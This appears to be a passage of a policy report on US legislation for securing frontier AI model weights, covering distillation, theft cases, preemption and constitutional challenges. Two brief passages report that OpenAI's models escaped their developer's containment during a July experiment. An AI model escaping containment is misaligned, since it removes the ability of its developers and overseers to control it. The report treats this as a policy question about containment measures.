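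A Chinese company with a stolen model might therefore struggle to serve hundreds of millions of customers. A military hacking unit needs to run far fewer copies, so theft would undo more of the controls' effect on espionage and weapons than on business. The thief would also have to keep stealing new models, because each one falls behind as the developer trains better ones.

Washington has not followed this argument consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is a powerful chip, one generation behind the best. The select committee and Buchanan both objected, and the committee cited reports that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach China's leading AI companies. If these sales narrow the gap in computing power, better security at American laboratories will protect a smaller lead.

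### What foreign actors are known to have taken

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. He told the select committee that insiders believe foreign governments regularly steal weights. He cited a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI and did not name any of the insiders.

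Other parts of his testimony give some reason for doubt. He put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and attributed the steady gap to distillation. If Chinese companies regularly received stolen weights, the gap should be smaller. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use, so the gap doesn't rule out theft. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't rule it out either, because a skilled intruder can go unnoticed and California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a theft that hurts nobody.

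There is much stronger evidence that trade secrets have been stolen. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding took more than a thousand files on Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. Toner (2026), who leads the research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, listed two more cases in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. An intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and learned how the company develops its technology, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. Toner did not attribute either breach to a government.

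Suspected spies have made at least one documented attempt. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a Chinese espionage group had sent its employees deceptive emails, according to Mahmood. None of the successful thefts on this list involved weights, so the state laws' clause on weight security would not have applied to them.

Distillation, which means copying a model through its outputs, is the best documented threat. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. By September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA were accusing six China-based companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The select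 committee also found a thriving resale market for access that American companies deny to Chinese users. One wholesaler handled more than $1 million of usage a day.

China rejects some of these accusations. Its embassy called the committee's earlier claims about the Chinese developer DeepSeek "groundless", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Experts also disagree about how much distillation helps. Toner testified that it can't be used to steal a whole model and that other factors, including real Chinese innovation, matter at least as much. The numbers in Anthropic's report support her caution. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, even though DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, against 13 million for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot. An essay in War on the Rocks attributes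 the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its training method.

Politicians often call all of this stealing. The select committee acknowledged that it used "steal" in a broad sense that includes conduct existing law may not cover. LaHood cited DeepSeek's alleged distillation as a reason for his bill, which covers copying through public interfaces. But the same evidence is a weak argument for a law on weights, because sixteen million exchanges with a public model show that Chinese companies want American developers' technology, not how well those developers protect their servers.

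### Sponsors and votes

The table compares the main measures by what they would require of developers and how much support they have had.

| Measure | Duty on private developers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3919, NSA playbook, 2025 | None | Introduced by 2 Republicans and 2 Democrats; Congress enacted a narrower version in the 2026 defence act |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Federal security standards for weights | Introduced by 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats and 1 independent; no vote |
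| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Introduced by 3 Republicans and 3 Democrats; no floor vote |
| California SB 53, version of May 2025 | Whistleblower protection | Senate 37–0 |
| California SB 53, final version | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits | Reported as Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |

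California's SB 53 is poor evidence of agreement between the parties. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records a unanimous Senate vote on May 28, 2025, and eight votes against the final text in September. The unanimous vote doesn't show support for the duty to publish and follow a framework, because Senator Wiener added that duty later. Both of the bill's listed sponsors were Democrats, and their party held enough seats in each chamber to pass it without Republican votes.

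Illinois is better evidence of bipartisan support. StateScoop's *Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models* reports support from both parties in both chambers. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so if the reported vote totals are right, at least 32 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate voted for a law that is stricter than California's.

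Even so, legislators voted on whole bills, and weight security was one of ten subjects that a framework must cover. A legislator could have voted yes because of the whistleblower rules or the audits. General polls about AI also reveal little about whether voters think companies should have to pay for stronger protection of their weights, because a voter who wants more regulation may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or children's safety.

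### Where companies and advocacy groups stand

AI companies have asked the government for help against theft more often than they have asked for legal duties to secure their models. In a February 2026 letter to the select committee, OpenAI asked the government to work with industry on norms and best practices against distillation. Anthropic wrote that month that "no company can solve this alone". Both companies would benefit from such help, since distillation lets competitors build cheaper rivals to their products.

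AI developers have also supported some duties. Anthropic backed the Illinois law, and Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state and local governments, welcomed the outside audits as "independent verification". In August, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity during development. This request went further because it concerned the level of protection as well as disclosure.

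Companies and officials still disagree about how secure the laboratories are now. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the low ratings reported in December 2026, saying that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic conceded in its own August report that its defences wouldn't stop the strongest attackers, and added that no other frontier developer's would either. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who criticized both companies' security, also called for the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help.

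TechNet, a trade group that represents technology executives, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it. It had called the June draft "a constructive starting point". Its response was mild for a bill with audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, and the prospect of one national standard may partly explain why.

The advocacy group ARI, which favours stricter rules than SB 53, endorsed H.R. 3919. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, described the bill as a first step toward "hardening lab security". Groups that want binding rules can support guidance without giving anything up, because an agency could later turn the guidance into a standard.

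The playbook bill would cost developers nothing. Political spending has targeted supporters of bills that impose duties on developers. For example, a fund backed by AI investors announced its campaign against Alex Bores after he sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

### Guidance or duties?

Congress enacted a narrower version of LaHood's playbook bill, which calls for security guidance, only six months after he introduced it. But it did so as part of the yearly defence act, and the original bill has had no recorded vote of its own. Chemical Facility Security News had expected the bill to get some bipartisan support in committee and noted that it included no regulatory authority. A member can vote for such a bill without choosing between the China hawks and the AI industry.

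The select committee's report of April 2026 suggests that this agreement has limits. Its eight sets of recommendations cover chipmaking equipment, chip sales, cloud access, smuggling, distillation and penalties for exporters, but none would require an AI developer to protect its weights better. On distillation, the committee wanted Congress to consider sanctions and prosecutions for the Chinese companies and to fund a centre where American companies could share information about threats.

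Lawmakers have also agreed on punishing foreign copying of American AI models. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which includes sanctions powers. Sokhansanj describes support for the bill as universal. Its burden falls on foreign companies, which have few allies in Congress.

The same month's hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" was only partly about model weights. Moolenaar devoted much of his opening to chip smuggling, including a case involving $2.5 billion of equipment (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, 2026). Democratic members raised chip packaging in Arizona and union jobs in Cleveland. Mahmood brought up weights, saying that the country was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP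 Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

Mahmood went further than the committee, suggesting that Congress let the Defense Department set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers, whether or not they sell to the military. He noted that some frontier developers no longer sell to the Pentagon, so the standards ordered in the 2026 defence act would not apply to them. He also proposed that the NSA run mock attacks on developers that volunteered.

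A proposal like this from a think tank close to the president's movement is good evidence that duties can appeal to conservatives. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, reached a similar position out of different concerns. He said AI safety rules should protect consumers and jobs, then asked the witnesses whether national security required "smart regulations" and a strong agency. Kyle Chan of Brookings agreed in general terms. Mahmood recommended giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $50 million to $100 million a year. The centre had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff.

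The FRONTIER Act's sponsors barely used the argument about China when they introduced the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they mostly talked about catastrophic risk, transparency and uniform national rules. None of the six sponsors mentioned China or theft, though Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, spoke of staying "ahead of our adversaries". She cited the escape of OpenAI's models that week as an example of what the bill should make public.

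These sponsors also seem to want different things from the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised it for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. They could agree on a bill about reports and audits but split if an official proposed an expensive minimum security standard for model weights.

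### Does the argument feed a race with China?

Moolenaar supported the playbook bill by saying that "the U.S. must win the AI race". Critics of this framing worry that it encourages the United States and China to build more powerful systems faster than they can make them safe. The framing can also undermine security, because a developer that must win a race can object to any precaution that slows its researchers, and many of the best defences against attacks by states slow them down.

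Supporters of stronger security can answer that theft makes a race worse. A company with a secure six-month lead can use some of that time for testing. If a rival can copy its model at any time, the company has no lead and little reason to wait. This argument holds only if the law makes developers accept some delay, which guidance can't do.

Blaming theft for China's progress can also lead to bad policy. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft. If Congress assumed this, it might expect better security to preserve an American lead that Chinese engineers are narrowing through their own work.

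### Secrecy and the public's right to know

A company can cite the threat of espionage to avoid telling the public about the risks of its models. Toner, who supports stronger protection for weights, argued that companies must not use concern about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold such information. She said developers should share information including test results, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their safeguards are sufficient, and how much they use AI to automate their own research. Very little of this overlaps with the trade secrets a thief would want.

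She also said that the public can read most of it, the government can receive results on weapons and hacking, and an auditor can examine the most sensitive material inside the company's offices. Mahmood likewise wanted Congress to protect employees who report security weaknesses, because some researchers complain that their companies discourage them from telling policymakers. Without such protection, secrecy rules meant to stop spies could also hide poor security from the officials responsible for security.

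### Incumbents and open models

The complaint that security laws protect today's leading companies is strongest for laws on distillation. The select committee's proposed definition of adversarial distillation would cover extracting a model's outputs to build a competing model in violation of the developer's terms of service. Sokhansanj argues that if every such violation counts as theft, the idea has no clear limit, and the leading companies would gain a new right to stop others from learning from their models. Those companies themselves learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing.

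American companies use distillation too. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to each other. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it could taint a method that academics and small developers depend on. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models.

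IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* defends government action even though it acknowledges that experts disagree about how serious the threat is. It argues that distillation partly gets around export controls, since a company can approach frontier performance with fewer restricted chips. Sokhansanj's alternative would address much of that concern. He would target the fake accounts and false identities, let developers share warnings with each other, and have CAISI study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities.

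Laws on weight security threaten open models much less, because they cover only unreleased weights. They could still hurt competition, because a start-up may have to pay for much the same isolated network as a company with a hundred times its revenue. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold reduces that problem but leaves some capable models unprotected.

### Foreign-born staff

Mahmood told the committee that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions earned their first degree in China. He inferred that most were Chinese nationals, and argued that China's National Intelligence Law gives them little choice but to cooperate with Chinese spies. The figure measures how many people Beijing might try to pressure, but it does not measure theft. Ding is the only person convicted so far of economic espionage involving AI.

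Suspicion on that scale does harm. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent and discouraged scientists. The select committee seems aware of the problem, since the witnesses at its June 2026 hearing on Chinese espionage included John C. Yang, the head of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, according to Small Wars Journal's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026).

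Pushing these researchers out could also defeat the purpose of the policy. Mahmood himself counts the ability to attract talent from around the world among America's advantages over China, and a researcher who leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one takes years of know-how with them. Developers can guard against insiders without sorting them by nationality. A rule that no one acting alone may copy weights works equally well against a spy, a bribed employee and a person whose family a foreign government is threatening.

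### Other dangers of AI

A law aimed only at theft would do nothing about a paying customer who misuses a model, or about a model that harms people while working as its developer intended. It would therefore not resolve Khanna's concern for consumers and workers. Members of Congress might also feel less pressure to address those other problems after passing a popular bill on Chinese theft.

However, some measures against theft also help contain the models themselves. Blocking outgoing traffic from a computing cluster makes it harder for a spy to copy the weights and for a model being tested to reach the internet. If Congress limited a security law to foreign theft, an agency might require this protection for stored weights but not for experiments like the one that OpenAI's models escaped in July.

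## Could these laws be displaced or struck down?

Congress can displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, but by December 2026 it had not done so, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the three. The president can't cancel a state law by executive order. If a developer challenged the laws in court, its best argument would be that they compel speech. That argument is much stronger against the duty to publish a framework than it would be against a duty to secure weights.

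### The failed attempts of 2025

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides, or preempts, state law where the two conflict. Congress can also preempt state law by barring states from legislating on a subject, even if it writes no federal rules to replace theirs.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium covered almost any law that would "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models or systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it would have blocked security standards as well as disclosure requirements. Senators tried to save it by cutting it to five years. That compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis against. The opposition was smaller than the count suggests, because some of the moratorium's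 supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described them circulating new language in November. The annual defence bill was the obvious place to put it because Congress always passes one. Negotiators left preemption out of the final text in December, which the trade publication MeriTalk attributed to strong resistance from both parties, despite Trump's support for the measure. Neither chamber held a separate vote on it.

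### From a freeze on development laws to three forbidden subjects

The two federal texts by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan treat state law differently. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens after a model's launch. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban to affect the three frontier laws most, but it noted that many other state laws cover both development and deployment.

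Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, their July bill, instead lists three subjects that closely match the contents of the state laws:

- a developer's disclosure of how it manages catastrophic risk, and of related test results and model characteristics;
- outside audits, certification and verification of that work;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents, including theft of weights.

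No state could "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The ban would have no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI developers, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, in which case all three state laws would remain in force. It might also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, in which case most of their contents would be displaced. The second reading better fits the sponsors' aim of avoiding a patchwork of state regulations, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. It also explains why the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. But a state would certainly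 argue for the first reading.

If the second reading is right, the bill would leave two gaps. Section 9 sets no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. It also protects every company that builds or owns an AI model, including those the federal duties don't cover. A software company with high revenue but little AI spending, for example, needs a framework under California law but wouldn't need one under the federal bill, so it would no longer need one.

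The table shows how each text would probably treat different state rules, assuming that "new" covers existing laws.

| State rule | June draft, for three years | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Blocked | Blocked |
| Follow one's own framework | Blocked | Unclear |
| Hire a yearly auditor | Blocked | Blocked |
| Report stolen weights | Blocked | Blocked |
| Require two people to approve every copy of the weights | Probably blocked | Probably allowed |
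| Protect whistleblowers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Sue under general consumer or nuisance law | Allowed | Allowed |

California's suit against OpenAI, described in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is based on general laws of this kind, so it could continue under either text.

Supporters of preemption want companies to have one set of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute essay on a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument is weak for the security of model weights, because the three states use the same clause word for word, but stronger for incident deadlines, audits and registration, where the states differ. On the other side, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September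 to regulate AI quickly while keeping the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

### Would a state security standard fall inside section 9?

If the FRONTIER Act passed and California then required two people to approve every copy of unreleased weights, a developer could obey without disclosing anything, hiring an auditor or reporting an incident. The rule therefore seems to fall outside all three subjects. The drafters could easily have added a fourth subject on protecting weights but didn't, even though section 9 mentions weights twice, once about giving assessors access to them and once about reporting their theft.

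The rule would be harder to enforce, because California could not require a certificate, an outside audit or a report after a theft. The attorney general could presumably still use a subpoena, since the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. The developer might object that a subpoena about its security is a forced disclosure to a state, but reading the bill that way would block nearly every investigation of an AI company.

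The rule could fail even if section 9 doesn't cover it. Courts set aside state laws that obstruct the purpose of a federal scheme, and have done so even when Congress expressly preserved some state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting passengers. The Supreme Court held that a state could not make a carmaker liable for choosing something other than an airbag. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Court treated federal approval of a drug's label as a minimum, and let a state jury hold the drugmaker liable for not giving a stronger warning.

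Whether state rules on securing model weights survive would depend on what the Under Secretary wrote. The bill's phrase "minimum requirements" suggests a floor that states may exceed, as in *Wyeth*. But if the Under Secretary explained that developers should be free to choose their own controls, a developer could cite *Geier* to challenge a state law that required a particular control.

Under the June draft, the state would have had a weaker case. Training produces the weights, so a rule on securing them before launch looks like a rule on development. A state might have saved the part that applies after launch, although storing weights is not the same as offering or using a model.

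### California's offer to accept federal reports

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal text must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's, but it doesn't have to require that reports go to California.

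A developer that wants to use the federal route must tell the office. After that, following the federal rule satisfies the state's reporting duty, and a violation of the federal rule also violates SB 53. New York's new office has a similar power over certain reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The California provision covers only incident reports, so the state can't accept a federal framework in place of its own.

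The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify, since it has a shorter deadline than California's and covers thefts that hurt nobody. A developer that chose the federal route and then concealed such a theft from the Commerce Department would owe California a penalty, even though California's definition doesn't cover the theft. But section 9 would probably stop California from collecting the penalty. The federal route is therefore most useful if Congress enacts a reporting rule without preempting the states.

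### What the president can do alone

A few days after preemption dropped out of the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. As BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains, it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order also gave other parts of the government work to do:

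- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.
- Commerce was also to deny states with such laws some of the unspent money in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

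None of this changes what a developer must do in California. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but not executive orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international ruling. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, before a state law is blocked, Commerce must identify it and refer it to the Justice Department, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

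The attorney general created the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026 (Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). In its first known case, the government joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination on April 24, siding with xAI. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state law the order had named, and that Commerce's list had been due on March 11. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* then reported that the law had been paused and that state legislators might soon replace it.

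The government's argument in that case would not work against the frontier laws. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies take account of race and sex. Requiring developers to describe how they secure their models does not involve race or sex.

There appears to be no public federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois laws, or any funding condition aimed at them. A funding condition would face legal problems. Congress decides how to spend federal money, so the president needs its permission to add conditions. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must also be clear and relate to the purpose of the money. A condition on broadband funding could fail the second requirement, because broadband has little to do with whether a developer publishes its safety plan.

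The order can't preempt state AI laws, but in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law preempting those imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more and more. Illinois enacted its frontier law the next month, and in November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce state AI laws (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)).

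### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law compels speech on a particular subject, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for some business disclosures. A state may require a company to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, as long as the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome. The outcome of a challenge to SB 53 would largely depend on which test the court chose.

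Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, favour a developer challenging such a law. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it had blocked a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that a frontier AI framework is similar because the state makes the developer give an opinion on how dangerous its product is, which is a disputed question.

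California can reply that both laws concerned which opinions and images people may see online, while a framework concerns the safety of an AI model. In the *NetChoice* case, the court suggested that requiring companies to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. The clause on weights is probably the part of the framework least open to challenge, because whether a company encrypts its weights is a factual and politically uncontroversial matter. The passages on how a developer defines and assesses catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, since experts disagree sharply about those questions.

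The nearest case about an AI disclosure law is also from California. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a state law that makes developers reveal what data they trained their models on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A judge denied a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was pending in the spring of 2026 (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). xAI's trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

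### Why securing weights is different

Compare two rules for the imaginary developer whose 2,000 employees can all open the server that holds its weights:

> A developer shall publish the number of people who can copy its unreleased weights.

> A developer shall let no more than fifty people copy its unreleased weights.

The first compels a statement, so a court must choose between strict scrutiny and *Zauderer*. The second restricts what employees can do with a file, and the developer can comply without saying anything. The First Amendment doesn't shield a business from ordinary rules of conduct just because it deals in speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, and did not treat the closure as a speech question.

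Arguing that AI development is protected expression would do little to help companies challenge security requirements. NetChoice, the technology trade association that brought the case about children, made this argument against Colorado's law, saying that "[e]very stage of AI development involves subjective, protected editorial judgments". It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about its feed as expression. But even if a developer expresses something by choosing how its model answers, limiting who may copy the weights doesn't change those answers.

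A developer might also argue that weights are computer code, which several appeals courts have recognised as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against distributing a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The argument would be much stronger against a law that banned a developer from publishing its weights than against a security duty for unreleased weights, which only supports the developer's own decision to keep them private.

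The duty to follow one's own plan falls between the two rules. Following a plan is conduct, but the state laws also require the developer to write and publish that plan. If a court struck down only the publication requirement, a state could argue that developers must still write a plan and follow it. SB 53 has a clause meant to preserve the rest of the act if a court invalidates part of it.

When California and New York replaced security standards with transparency requirements in 2025, they chose an approach that is easier to challenge under the First Amendment. But security standards cost companies more, which makes them easier to challenge on interstate commerce grounds.

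### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate interstate trade, and courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that trade too much. A state law that favours local companies over out-of-state ones is nearly always invalid. The three frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a court would use the milder test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails only if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

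xAI raised an objection of this kind against Colorado, along with one about compelled speech, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes. NetChoice complained that Colorado would regulate developers with no presence in the state if their systems affected a single resident.

The most important recent decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), went against a similar complaint about California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat, but the Supreme Court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has large effects outside the state.

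California's pork ban covered only pork sold in California, so a farmer could in principle keep separate pens for other markets. A developer can't secure a model for Californians only, because a thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Texas gets the same file. One state's security standard would in effect apply nationwide, which helps developers who challenge it. They could cite *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block company takeovers across the country, even where none of the shareholders lived in Illinois.

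California's best reply is that several leading developers are based there and that its residents would be among the victims if someone misused a stolen model. Illinois and New York can make the second point as confidently, but not the first. A legislature can strengthen its position by limiting the duty to companies that offer models in the state, and New York's act already requires some such connection.

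Differences between state rules do not by themselves make a burden excessive if a company can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. The current clauses are identical, so complying with more than one adds almost no burden. A serious problem would arise if one state required a security method that another prohibited.

### Intrusion on national security

Opponents could argue that these state laws intrude on defence and foreign relations, which belong to the federal government, because theft by foreign spies involves both. OpenAI used a political version of this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Legally, a state law fails if it conflicts with a federal policy towards other countries. Under *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), it may also fail without such a conflict if it has more than an "incidental or indirect effect" on foreign relations, though courts have rarely relied on that decision.

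The closest case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a California law that required insurers to publish information about policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. It did so because the president had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlements. A developer could argue that compulsory state rules similarly undermine the White House's voluntary approach to testing frontier models.

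But the policy in *Garamendi* was part of an agreement with foreign governments, while the testing scheme is an arrangement with American companies. The state laws don't mention any country. They regulate how businesses manage dangers to the public, as states have always done, and the same security measures protect against local criminals and foreign spies. A conflicting state rule would be more likely to be displaced if the federal government made an agreement with another government on securing AI models.

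Conflicts are more likely in particular cases than across a whole law. The FBI might want a developer to keep an intrusion secret while agents watch the intruder, even as a state reporting deadline runs out. Or the Defense Department might require a supplier to keep secret a security measure that the supplier's framework would otherwise reveal. SB 53 addresses some of these conflicts by allowing redactions for national security and by not applying where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. It has no exception for an investigation that needs more time than the reporting deadline allows. State data-breach laws commonly let police request a delay, and a legislature that expanded its incident reporting requirements to cover every theft of model weights would need a similar rule.
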